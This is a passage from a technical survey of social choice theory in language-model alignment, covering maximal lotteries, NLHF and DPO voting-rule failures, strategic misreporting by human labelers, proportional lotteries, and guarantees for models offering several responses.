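In other cases the lottery is not random enough. If y and z are the only responses and 51% of people prefer y, the model always gives y, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. If the shares reverse, the model always gives z. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), covered in a later section, addresses this sensitivity to changes in the population.

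Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF reflects diversity better than RLHF, and illustrate this with three types of people whose preferences form a cycle. NLHF gives each of three responses about a third of the time, and these probabilities shift smoothly as the mix of types changes. RLHF gives a single response and can switch abruptly to another. NLHF's advantage in this example depends on the cycle. When two groups disagree about two responses, NLHF without a penalty gives only the larger group's choice, so drawing more answers from the same model does not help the smaller group, as a later section explains.

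Defenders of maximal lotteries can point out that any other lottery would lose to the majority's choice, but the loss may be tiny. If 51% of people prefer y and 49% prefer z, a model that gives the two responses in those proportions has a win rate of 49.5% against always giving y, with ties counting half. Half a percentage point is a weak reason to ignore 49% of people. With a 70–30 split, the proportional model's win rate falls to 44%, so the argument for following the majority is stronger.

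The KL penalty also makes the result less extreme. If the starting model gives y and z equal probability, the penalized game gives y a probability of 52.5% when β = 0.1 and 73% when β = 0.01. A developer could choose β to get nearly proportional answers, but the result would also depend on the starting model's probabilities, which don't come from people's votes.

#### Changing the payoffs

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* whether a different payoff could avoid the problem. They replace the share P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ, and assume that no pair is tied. The game is guaranteed to select a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for every t above one half and less than Ψ(½) for every t below it.

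This helps a developer with an imperfect preference model. If the model gets every majority right and treats identical responses as tied, errors in the size of the majorities do not affect the choice of a Condorcet winner. But it also means that when there is a Condorcet winner, no payoff with this property can give any probability to the response a minority prefers, however narrow the majorities are.

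A payoff that is continuous at one half must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) to keep every equilibrium inside the Smith set. The usual payoff does, but a preference model may estimate that 60% prefer A to B when A comes first and that 45% prefer B to A when B comes first. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee that such estimates add up to one, so a language model trained with them may give responses from outside the Smith set.

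They also study preference matching, which requires the model to give responses in proportion to the support for them. When people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores r(y), the target is π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). Two responses with 51% and 49% support would then get 51% and 49% of the answers. Shi and colleagues prove that no game can have this target as its only equilibrium in every case if three conditions hold:

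- The payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities.
- The payoff for two identical responses is a constant.
- Neither the function nor the constant changes with the target or the number of responses.

A suitable game exists if the payoff may depend on the number of responses, but a developer cannot count all the texts a model might write. The theorem does not cover games with a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues also note that a modified form of RLHF achieves preference matching.

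Whether developers should want preference matching depends on the prompt. It gives minority views a share of the answers, which is useful for matters of taste but means that some answers to factual questions repeat misconceptions. The maximal lottery avoids this when most people know the right answer, but when most people don't, it returns the misconception every time.

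## How one person's change of ranking moves the trained model

A maximal lottery depends only on people's rankings, but the result of training also depends on the starting lottery ρ. Holliday and colleagues therefore call the voting rules behind training methods "reference-dependent". They study how a rule's output changes when one person revises a ranking, when one more person joins, and when a developer uses the same data in a different order. Their theorems have computer-checked proofs.

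### Three rules with a starting model

Each rule multiplies the starting probability of a response by a factor, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

| Rule | New probability of y, before rescaling | Source of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) | r(y) is the Bradley–Terry score fitted to the profile |
| NLHF | ρ(y) × exp(W(y)/β) | W(y) is the chance that a random person prefers y to a response from the trained model, with ties counting half |
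| Proportional Borda | ρ(y) × exp(η × S(y)) | S(y) is the number of Borda points y gets from all people together |

Proportional Borda is the standard for comparison, and the constant η sets how strongly each point affects it. When rankings are complete and all pairs count equally, offline IPO, an existing variant of DPO, produces proportional Borda with an η that shrinks as the number of people grows.

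The DPO formula requires finite scores. These exist unless the responses can be split into two sets such that nobody prefers any response in the second set to any in the first. Finite scores exist for 1,320 of the 1,399 profiles from CoVal, OpenAI's collection of rankings.

For DPO and proportional Borda, the factor depends only on the profile. For NLHF it also depends on the trained model, so a change in the probability of one response changes the factors of all the others. This causes most of the problems with NLHF described below.

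### Moving a response up

A rule is monotone if a response never becomes less likely when people move it up in their rankings and change nothing else. DPO and proportional Borda are monotone whatever their settings, but NLHF without a penalty is not. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also notes this about NLHF.

For the necklace prompt, suppose that some of the people who rank A, B, C, making up 5% of the population, had first ranked B, A, C. Moving A to the top of their rankings gives the original profile. The table shows A's probability before and after this change, for a starting model that gives all three responses equally often.

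| Penalty weight β | A before | A after |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 56% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 44% |

Without a penalty, A loses probability because it now beats B by more. To stop a rival that always gives A from winning, the lottery must give more probability to C, the only response that beats A, and part of the increase comes from A.

A penalty of 0.1 removes the problem in this example. Holliday and colleagues prove that for complete strict rankings, NLHF is monotone for every profile and every starting model exactly when the penalty β is at least 1/8. This threshold stays the same if people may rank responses as tied, but rises to 3/8 if they may leave pairs uncompared.

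The proof of the threshold shows that a penalized game can lower an answer's probability when more people rank it first, even without a majority cycle. Suppose 90% of people rank three answers good, fair, poor, and 10% rank them fair, good, poor. The starting model almost always gives the poor answer, with a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the fair one and 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴ for the good one. With β = 0.01, NLHF raises the good answer to 45% and the fair one to 10%, and lowers the poor one to 45%. If the other 10% also put the good answer first, the good answer's probability falls to 37%, and that of the poor answer, which everyone ranks last, rises to 56%.

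The good answer's advantage over the poor one is largest when each is compared with the fair answer. When the fair answer becomes rarer, the gap between the good and poor answers' expected margins therefore shrinks, from 1.080 to 1.072. At β = 0.01, this small change cuts the odds of the good answer over the poor one by a third.

Moving a response up in one person's ranking helps it directly but can also hurt it indirectly, by changing the probabilities of its opponents. In the worst case for complete rankings, the indirect effect is about 1/(8β) times as large as the direct effect, so it can outweigh the direct effect only if β is below 1/8.

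Published experiments used much weaker penalties. Munos and colleagues tried four values between 0.005 and 0.02 and chose 0.008 for their main comparison. A developer could raise β to 1/8 to guarantee monotonicity, but NLHF could then multiply the odds of one response over another by at most exp(8), or about 3,000. If the starting model makes a bad answer a million times as likely as a good one, the bad answer would still be more likely after training, even if everyone preferred the good one.

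### Adding a person

Positive involvement requires that a response not become less likely when a new person who ranks it first joins. Negative involvement requires that it not become more likely when the new person ranks it last. These properties are separate from monotonicity. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) point out in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* that instant runoff satisfies positive involvement but is not monotone.

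Proportional Borda satisfies both. With four responses, a new participant gives three points to their favorite and at most two to any other, so the favorite's score rises more than any other response's.

DPO violates both for every β, even though it ranks responses in the Borda order when rankings are complete and the starting probabilities are equal. Suppose three people rank the necklace answers A, C, B; C, A, B; and C, B, A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives odds of 3.14 to 1 that a random person prefers A to B. When a fourth person joins and ranks them A, B, C, the odds fall to exactly 3 to 1, although the newcomer prefers A to B. This is because the newcomer also ranks B above C, which had the highest fitted score, and being ranked above a high-scoring response raises B's own score a lot.

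With β = 0.1, training raises these odds to the tenth power, so the small change matters if A and B have similar probabilities after training. If the starting model is 75,000 times as likely to give B as A and almost never gives C, then A's probability after training is 56% without the fourth person and 44% with them.

NLHF also violates both properties for every β, even with equal starting probabilities. But a person whose favorite becomes less likely has not necessarily lost by joining, since their second choice may have gained at the expense of their last. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, prove that nobody loses by joining under maximal lotteries, in the sense that if we draw one response from the lottery with the newcomer and one from the lottery without them, the newcomer is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second.

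The proof uses only the definition of a maximal lottery. The new lottery at least ties with the old one when the newcomer is counted, and the old lottery at least ties with the new one when the newcomer is left out. Both can be true only if the newcomer does not favor the old lottery. With a KL penalty, the same steps show that a newcomer can lose by joining, but only if their joining leaves the trained model closer to its starting point.

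This guarantee makes the involvement failures of maximal lotteries look less serious than their definition suggests. DPO has no such guarantee, so the same reasoning does not apply to its failures.

### Training in two stages

Developers often train a model in stages, each starting from the model the last one produced. A rule is commutative if training on one group's rankings and then another's gives the same result as training in the reverse order. Holliday and colleagues take this property from the theory of rational belief, where learning two facts in either order should lead to the same conclusion.

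DPO and proportional Borda are commutative because each stage multiplies the probabilities by a factor that depends only on that stage's profile, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Proportional Borda with a fixed η has the further advantage that two stages give the same result as one stage on the pooled rankings, because Borda points add up. DPO lacks this property because two stages on the same rankings apply the factor twice, while one stage on two pooled copies of them applies it once.

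NLHF is not commutative for any β. Take a starting model that gives A, B and C equally often. One training stage uses three people whose rankings form a symmetrical cycle, and the other uses one person who ranks A, B, C. If the cycle comes first, it doesn't change the model, because all three responses do equally well. Training on the single person's ranking then shifts the model towards A. If the single person comes first, the model already favors A when training on the cycle starts. C then does better than average because it beats A, so the cycle moves the model again.

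For one CoVal prompt with responses A to D, the researchers split the participants into two groups and applied NLHF with β = 0.01. NLHF gave almost all the probability to D under one order and to B under the other.

### The tests on CoVal

To see how often such failures occur with real rankings, the researchers took starting probabilities from three pretrained models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo. For each model, they computed the probability of writing each of the four responses to a prompt, then rescaled the four probabilities to add up to one. They then applied the formulas to every profile, changing or removing one person's ranking at a time.

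A profile counts as sensitive if one such change moves the probability of the relevant response by at least 0.01. Between 13 and 332 profiles are sensitive, depending on the rule, the model and β. The table shows how many sensitive profiles have at least one violation of 0.01 or more.

| Property and rule | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, NLHF, β = 0.01 | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 172 (3.5%) |
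| Involvement, NLHF, β = 0.01 | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
| Involvement, DPO, β = 0.1 | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |

Every figure in the table is less than 2% of all profiles. None of the three models has any monotonicity violations at β = 0.05, well below the theoretical threshold of 1/8. That threshold covers the worst possible profile and starting model, so a smaller β may be enough for a developer.

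Most violations change a probability by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 at the median, but some are far larger:

- Under NLHF, one person moved a response up, and its probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45.
- Under DPO, a person who ranked a response first joined, and its probability fell from 0.87 to 0.27.
- Under DPO, a person who ranked a response last joined, and its probability rose from 0.07 to more than 0.99.

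Failures of commutativity are much more common. With β = 0.01, between 18% and 21% of all profiles can be split into two groups whose order changes the result by at least 0.01. Among those profiles, the median difference is at least 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. These rates are lower bounds because the researchers skipped profiles with more than 12 distinct rankings and kept people with the same ranking together. But a profile with 12 distinct rankings has 2,047 possible splits and is counted if the order matters for just one of them, so a developer who divides people at random would see large differences less often than these figures suggest.

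#### Concentrated starting probabilities

The starting models often favored one response by an enormous factor. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so modest differences per token multiply into huge ratios. In the case where DPO's result fell from 0.87 to 0.27, the starting probability of the response was about 10⁻¹⁴.

DPO's largest failures come from very unequal starting probabilities. Training multiplies a very large starting ratio by a very large factor in the opposite direction, and when the two nearly cancel, a small change in a fitted score decides the result. When the starting probabilities were equal, DPO's involvement violations were negligible.

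NLHF's violations can occur even when the starting probabilities are not concentrated on a few responses. With equal starting probabilities, one person moving a response up reduced its probability from 0.73 to 0.53, and adding a person who ranked a response first reduced that response's probability from 0.23 to 0.04. When the researchers made the models' own starting probabilities less extreme without changing their order, every kind of violation still occurred, although some became smaller.

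Concentration also means that most profiles have little effect on the trained model. DPO with β = 0.1 changed the starting lottery by at least 0.01 for only 154 to 199 of the 1,320 eligible profiles, depending on the model. For some of the others, the model may have started with the response that people liked best. Still, the rankings of about 17 people usually have no visible effect, which is arguably a bigger problem than one person's ranking occasionally having the wrong effect.

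#### Actual fine-tuning

The formulas don't account for how training on one response affects similar ones, so Holliday and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models. They trained a separate small set of added weights for each profile that the formula predicted would change the model.

DPO training closely matched the theory, reproducing 18 of 19 predicted involvement violations in Qwen2.5, 20 of 21 in Qwen3 and all 27 in Mistral-Nemo. The match was worse when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 on 154 profiles at once, which is closer to how developers work. The close match therefore shows that DPO follows its voting rule on an isolated prompt, but it is weaker evidence about a model trained on thousands of prompts together.

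The NLHF experiments used Nash-MD, and the formula matched the training results well overall, with some extreme outliers. Sometimes the formula gave nearly all the probability to a popular response that the starting model almost never produced, while training settled on another response that the starting model produced more often. Large failures of commutativity still appeared in at least a third of the predicted cases.

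The training settings may partly explain the outliers. The researchers trained each model only against itself, without blending in the starting model. Munos and colleagues do not expect that version to converge reliably, and in their summarization experiments, a blend with a small weight on the starting model worked best.

### Whether rare violations matter

Holliday and Pacuit describe two reactions to a rule that violates such a property. One is to worry only if violations are frequent. The other is to treat any violation as a sign that the rule picks winners on a mistaken principle, which casts doubt on its other results.

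They also argue that raw frequencies mislead because one more voter rarely changes the result in a large electorate, so even a badly flawed rule will rarely hurt a voter's favorite. They suggest dividing the frequency of violations by how often a single voter makes any candidate lose. Counting only sensitive profiles follows the same idea. However, a profile counts if any one of its 17 or so people triggers a violation, so this does not mean that one influential vote in seven backfires under DPO.

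Elections provide a rough comparison. In *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, McCune and Graham-Squire (2023) examined 1,079 elections that used the single transferable vote, which extends instant runoff to several seats. They found anomalies in 62 of them, or 5.7%. Their test was broader than the search over single people in CoVal, because it allowed groups of ballots to change and included anomalies in which a candidate loses a seat because more seats are available. A search over groups in CoVal would find at least as many violations as the search over single people did.

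For a model that serves millions, a change in a group's rankings matters more than a change in one person's. Recruiting more people makes each person's influence negligible, but it does not reduce the effect of 5% of the population changing their minds in the same direction, as in the necklace example.

Holliday and colleagues question using the axioms behind maximal lotteries to argue for NLHF, since those axioms are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity. They do not conclude that developers should abandon NLHF or DPO. In practice, the order of training is probably the most pressing of these problems for NLHF, because it has the largest effects and developers already train in stages. Developers can avoid this problem by pooling all the rankings into one stage, but they then have to retrain from the original model whenever new rankings arrive.

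## Proportional lotteries and the incentive to misreport

Without a KL penalty, RLHF and NLHF can both give zero probability to a response that 49% of people rank first. Random dictatorship picks a person at random and gives their favorite response, so each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. For the necklace prompt, the model would give A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%.

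Minorities keep their share of the probability because random dictatorship has no threshold. If 1% of people change their favorite from y to z, the probability of z rises by one percentage point. With two responses, a majority rule changes its choice only when z's share of favorites passes one half. However, proportional shares lead to a lower win rate against some alternatives. In the necklace example, random dictatorship has a win rate of about 47% against always giving A, counting each tie as half a win, while the maximal lottery has 50%.

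Random dictatorship also gives nobody a reason to lie. A person's ranking matters only if the draw picks that person, and then only its top response counts. Voting theorists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can do better by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit.

### False rankings that pay

The Borda rule is not strategyproof. In the necklace example, B narrowly beats A, but the 40% who rank A, B, C prefer A. They can lower B's total by reporting A, C, B instead. The table shows the Borda totals.

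| Share of people who falsely report A, C, B | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | B |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | A |
| All 40% | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.25 | C |

The trick works if more than 5% but fewer than 20% of people use it. If the whole group uses it, their last choice, C, wins. To benefit, they need to know roughly how everyone else will rank the responses and how many of their allies will lie.

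Maximal lotteries reward some false rankings too. Suppose the necklace population has 20 people, 8 of whom rank A, B, C. If one of the eight reports B, A, C instead, the lottery changes from 50% A, 20% B and 30% C to about 56%, 22% and 22%. This moves probability from that person's last choice to their first and second, so they gain however strongly they feel about each. Their false report exploits the monotonicity failure described in the previous section.

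### The theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved that nearly every rule that picks one response has this problem. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same result in 1975. The theorem assumes that a fixed, finite group of people may submit any rankings, and that the rule always picks a single response without using chance. If at least three responses can win, then either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, or the rule has a dictator, who always gets their favorite among the responses that can win.

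Chance allows a few more rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that turn strict rankings of a finite list into a lottery. His definition of strategyproof is demanding. A false ranking must never raise a person's expected satisfaction, for any strengths of preference that fit their true ranking. He proved that every such rule chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, between rules of two kinds:

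- Only one person's ranking affects the result.
- The result is always one of two fixed responses.

A developer could draw two responses at random and hold a majority vote between them. People have no reason to lie, since each vote concerns only two options. But if everyone ranks A first, B second and C third, the model still gives B one time in three, when the draw leaves out A.

A corollary, which Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, rules out such results. If there are at least three responses and the rule never returns a response when everyone prefers the same other response, then the rule must draw a dictator with fixed probabilities. Rules restricted to two responses are excluded because everyone might prefer a third. A rule that uses only one person's ranking must return that person's favorite, because everyone else might share that ranking. *The Impossibility of Extending Random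 Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) points out that if the rule must also treat everyone equally, only random dictatorship with equal chances remains.

Dropping the unanimity condition gains little. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) shows that, with M responses, any strategyproof rule with no element of random dictatorship sometimes gives a probability of at least 1/M to a response that everyone ranks below another. Ignoring the rankings and choosing uniformly at random does no worse on this measure.

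Two of the premises are open to question. The first is that the rule must deter lying for every possible strength of preference. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* explores what becomes possible if the rule need only deter people whose preferences fall within a chosen set. The second is that rankings have no ties, but many of CoVal's do. If the person drawn has several favorites, the rule can draw another person to choose among them, and so on, without giving anybody a reason to lie.

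### Motive and knowledge

People have reason to submit a false ranking only if they care what the model says, understand roughly how the rule works, and have enough influence to change the result. Contractors such as the 40 who worked on InstructGPT have enough influence, but they probably lack a motive because they get paid whichever response wins. Public exercises such as CoVal are more vulnerable to misreporting, since their participants may well care what the model says on disputed questions, and with about 17 people per prompt, each has real influence.

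Feedback from ordinary users is even harder to control. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work on annotators' incentives typically assumes contracted professionals. Its method shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and uses their choices as evidence of how well they judge. This should catch careless users, but a campaigner could judge most answers honestly and lie only about the few that matter to the campaign.

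*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that annotators may start answering strategically once they understand how training combines their answers. The worry is reasonable, but the studies below only show what strategic annotators could achieve and don't measure how common they are.

### Strategic labelers in reward training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the goal of training is to maximize average reward. They show that two existing methods for learning from diverse labelers can be manipulated.

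In one example, the first labeler cares only about one feature and the second only about another. A balanced response has 0.5 units of each feature, and a one-sided response has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. If both labelers are honest, the balanced response wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, the one-sided response wins, which raises the first labeler's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to zero.

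When there are many labelers, one of them can do almost unlimited damage by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. Complete rankings limit this exaggeration because a person can reorder the responses but cannot claim to feel a hundred times as strongly as everyone else.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with N labelers, a strategyproof method (one that prevents all manipulation) may achieve only 1/N of the best possible average reward. They therefore settle for an approximate solution that estimates each labeler's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. A labeler whose weight is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating it.

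The possible gain from lying then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. But the proof assumes that the model can adjust the average level of each feature independently, which is doubtful for text. For example, detailed answers tend to be long, so a developer cannot freely vary length and detail.

*The Alignment Game* (2025) has a more encouraging result. It models two parties who repeatedly select a model's training data, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting its preferences. But the proof covers only two parties, so it gives little assurance to a developer who collects rankings from hundreds of people.

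#### Random dictatorship in a single model

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that random dictatorship does not require a separate model for each person. They assume that a model repeatedly chooses between two options and that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the options' features. A single model can then match, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, the expected satisfaction each person would get if the developer drew one person at random and used the model that suits that person best.

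Ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons can produce such a model if people answer without noise and the choice of labeler does not depend on the query. The model must also sample its choice from the fitted probabilities instead of always taking the option with the higher score. Since each query offers only two options, this setting leaves out compromises that many people would rank second.

### Population-proportional alignment

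A developer can count how many people rank each response first from complete rankings, but not from pairwise shares alone, because populations with different favorites can produce the same shares. For example, profiles X and Y from the section on collecting rankings have the same pairwise shares, but random dictatorship would choose B a third of the time in X and never in Y.

Kim and colleagues therefore ask how close a method can come to proportional shares using pairwise data alone. They measure population-proportional alignment by α, the lowest ratio of a response's probability to the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship has α = 1, and a rule that never selects some person's favorite has α = 0. No rule can always select the Condorcet winner and keep α above zero, because always selecting that response gives other people's favorites zero probability.

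Anyone who ranks y first also prefers y to every other response, so the share of people whose favorite is y can be no larger than u(y), the lowest share that y gets against any other response. Their method uses this upper bound, giving each response a probability proportional to u(y). For the necklace prompt, u is 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. These upper bounds add up to 1, as the true shares do, so they must equal the true shares, and the method matches random dictatorship exactly.

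The values usually add up to more than 1, and α is guaranteed to be at least 1 divided by their sum. In simulations with 20 responses, this guaranteed level averaged 0.34. No method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee more than α = 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. If people split evenly on every pair, the data give no reason to favor any response, even though half of the population might have the same favorite.

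#### A limit on what lying can gain

Proportional shares also limit manipulation. Kim and colleagues prove that if a share w of people have the same favorite, they cannot raise that favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by submitting false rankings. This limit is loose, since it allows a 25% group to raise its favorite's probability to 62.5%. A tighter limit is u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the favorite's value of u(y) under honest rankings.

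In their example of manipulation under Borda, 30% of the population rank three responses D, E, F, 45% rank them E, D, F, and 25% rank them F, D, E. Borda picks D. If the 45% group falsely reports E, F, D, Borda picks E, so the lie raises the probability of the group's favorite from 0% to 100%. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises it from 36% to 45%, which is the group's true share and also the sharper limit.

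The method is not strategyproof, as the example shows. The limit covers only the probability of a group's favorite, so a group might still gain by misreporting to make its second choice more likely and its last choice less likely.

#### Experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The three language model experiments used simulated people. In one, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colors. In the other two, 80% wanted one kind of answer and 20% another, such as explanations for schoolchildren or for PhD students. The win rates below are measured against a random film or the starting model.

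| Task | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| | NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| | Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Colors | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| | Proportional | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Friendly or unfriendly style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |
| | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |

The film results support the theory and show how much win rate a developer may have to give up. A variant of the method gives extra weight to responses with a high u(y), which lets the developer choose a point between the two extremes. In the film data, one group's false rankings raised its favorite's probability by an average of 0.061 under RLHF and 0.012 under NLHF, but by less than 0.001 under a mild setting of this variant.

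The language model results are much weaker. With two kinds of answer, the theory predicts α = 1, but training reached only 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style. At 0.14, a 20% minority would get its kind of answer about 3% of the time. Part of the gap may be measurement error, since GPT-4.1 classified the answers, but the experiments do not show that the method makes a real language model proportional.

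### When everyone shares a second choice

A model can be perfectly proportional even though almost everyone would prefer a different one. Suppose each of n people has a different favorite response, and all of them rank the same response y second. This is quite plausible for open-ended text, where people may prefer different wording but agree on a good general answer.

Random dictatorship picks each person's favorite with probability 1/n and never picks y. A person likes the result at least as much as y only if it is their own favorite, so the win rate against always picking y is 1/n, or 1% with 100 people.

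Drawing several responses and letting each person choose among them helps very little. The chance that k independent draws include a given person's favorite is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ, or about k/n when k is much smaller than n. With 100 people and five draws, this chance is 4.9%, so y still wins more than 95% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove a guarantee of 5/6, or about 83%, for five responses.

The pairwise method of Kim and colleagues does better here, but only because its estimate of people's favorites is wrong. Since y beats every other response by 99 to 1, the method gives y about half the time, although nobody ranks it first. This error nearly disappears in a different population. Suppose there are 1,000 responses besides y, each person ranks a random 100 of them above y, and people are evenly split on how the others compare with each other. The method then gives y less than 1% of the time,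 and its win rate against always giving y is about 11%.

In the case with 100 people, suppose that everyone finds the other people's favorites worthless. Random dictatorship gives each person their favorite one time in 100, so they would all prefer to always get y, their shared second choice, if they value it at more than a hundredth of their favorite. Gibbard used a compromise of this kind to prove that, with at least three responses, a strategyproof rule that never returns a lottery when everyone would prefer another must have a single, permanent dictator. A developer who wants a guarantee against missing such a compromise, but won't accept a dictator, therefore has to use a rule that sometimes rewards lying.

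## Offering several responses: the robust alignment guarantee

No model that gives only one response can guarantee a win rate above one half on every prompt, but a model that gives several can if each person takes the one they like best. Cai and Zheng base their definition of robust alignment on this arrangement.

Let k be the number of responses the model gives. A policy now assigns probabilities to sets of k responses, and a set may contain the same response more than once. The win rate is defined as before, except that the person compares the best member of the set with the rival's response. The policy is (k, f(k))-robustly aligned if its win rate is at least f(k) against every rival that gives one response, on every prompt.

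A family of policies, one for each k, achieves asymptotic universal alignment if f(k) tends to 1 as k grows. This is easy if f(k) can approach 1 slowly. A model that picks uniformly at random from 1,000 responses will eventually include all of them if it draws often enough, but if everyone has the same favorite, nine draws include it less than 1% of the time. It is therefore more useful to ask how high f(k) can be when k is small enough that a person might read all the responses.

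### Comparing sets by their best member

People rank single responses, so the definition needs a rule for comparing sets. Cai and Zheng assume that people judge a set only by the member they rank highest. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Group Fairness in Committee Selection*, make the same assumption for elections that fill several seats. So does the older Chamberlin–Courant voting rule, which adds up the Borda scores that voters give their favorite members of each set and picks the set with the highest total.

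The rule suits someone choosing one draft email to send. It is less suitable for someone who reads several answers to see both sides of a question, because that person benefits from more than one response. It also ignores bad responses, so a set with one excellent response and three offensive ones counts as much as the excellent response alone.

For the necklace prompt with k = 2, the win rates are as follows.

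| Set offered | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| A and C | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| B and C | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the model offers two of three responses, the one left out wins only among people who rank it first. Always offering A and B gives a win rate of at least 75% against each response. A lottery over the pairs raises this to at least 89% if the model offers A and B 43% of the time, A and C 30%, and B and C 27%.

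A robustly aligned model must at least sometimes offer any response that more than a 1 − f(k) share of people rank first. If a share w of people rank y first and the model never offers y, a rival that always gives y wins with all of those people, so the model's win rate is at most 1 − w.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for how often y must appear. If the model offers y with probability q, it loses to y at least w(1 − q) of the time, so q must be at least 1 − (1 − f(k))/w.

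### The guarantee of k/(k+1)

For every k and every profile, some lottery over sets of k responses has a win rate of at least k/(k+1) against every rival. The proof starts with an easier problem, in which the choice of k responses can depend on the rival's lottery.

Suppose the rival draws its response from a lottery q. The model can draw k responses independently from the same q. For any given person, at most one of these k + 1 draws can be strictly better than all the others. The draws are interchangeable, so each has the same chance of being that one, and this chance is at most 1/(k+1). The model loses only if the rival's draw is strictly best, so it loses with probability at most 1/(k+1) for every person, and therefore also on average over the population.

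The model doesn't have access to q, so consider a game in which the model chooses a lottery over sets of k responses to maximize the win rate, and the rival chooses a lottery over single responses to minimize it. If the rival had to commit first, the model could copy its lottery and get a win rate of at least k/(k+1). By the minimax theorem, the model also has a lottery that guarantees at least k/(k+1) when it commits first, whatever the rival does. A policy can use such a lottery for each prompt separately.

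With k = 1, this is the maximal lottery. Cheng and colleagues proved the first such result for larger sets, using a longer argument. They showed that some lottery keeps the average share of people who prefer any given rival below 1/k. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives the short proof, which improves the bound to 1/(k+1), and credits it to later work by Jiang and colleagues. Cai and Zheng adapted the proof to language models.

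| Responses given | Guaranteed win rate | Favorites that must sometimes appear | How often a 40% favorite must appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | More than 50% of people | No minimum |
| 2 | 67% | More than 33% | At least 17% of the time |
| 4 | 80% | More than 20% | At least 50% |
| 9 | 90% | More than 10% | At least 75% |

The threshold in the third column is also used in elections. At most k responses can each be the favorite of more than 1/(k+1) of the people, so a set of k responses has room for all of them. Voting theorists call the smallest number of voters above this share the Droop quota. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017) uses it to define a stable committee, which is one where no group of at least that size prefers the same outside candidate to every member.

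The guarantee also protects compromises that are nobody's favorite, such as y, the second choice of all 100 people in the previous section. When the rival gives y, a set of five responses without y can satisfy at most five of those people. To reach a win rate of 5/6, the model must therefore offer y at least 82% of the time.

However, a model can meet the guarantee and still fail the same people every time. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 20% prefer B. A model that gives A four times has a win rate of 80% against B, exactly what the guarantee requires for k = 4, but the minority never sees B. Cai and Zheng use an example of this form to show that very different policies can satisfy the definition. "Universal" describes the limit as k grows, and for any particular k, up to 1/(k+1) of people may be left out.

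#### Finding the lottery

A linear program can find the best lottery over sets when there are few responses, but the number of sets grows quickly with the number of responses. There are 4,845 ways to choose four different responses from 20, and about 41 billion ways to choose four from 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues play the game repeatedly to avoid having to list every set. In each round, their algorithm finds a set that does well against the rival's current lottery, then shifts the rival's probability towards responses that many people prefer to that set. The final lottery picks at random from the sets found in all the rounds. With enough rounds, this lottery can come as close to the best possible result as the developer wants. The algorithm needs only a sample of people in each round to compare a set with a rival.

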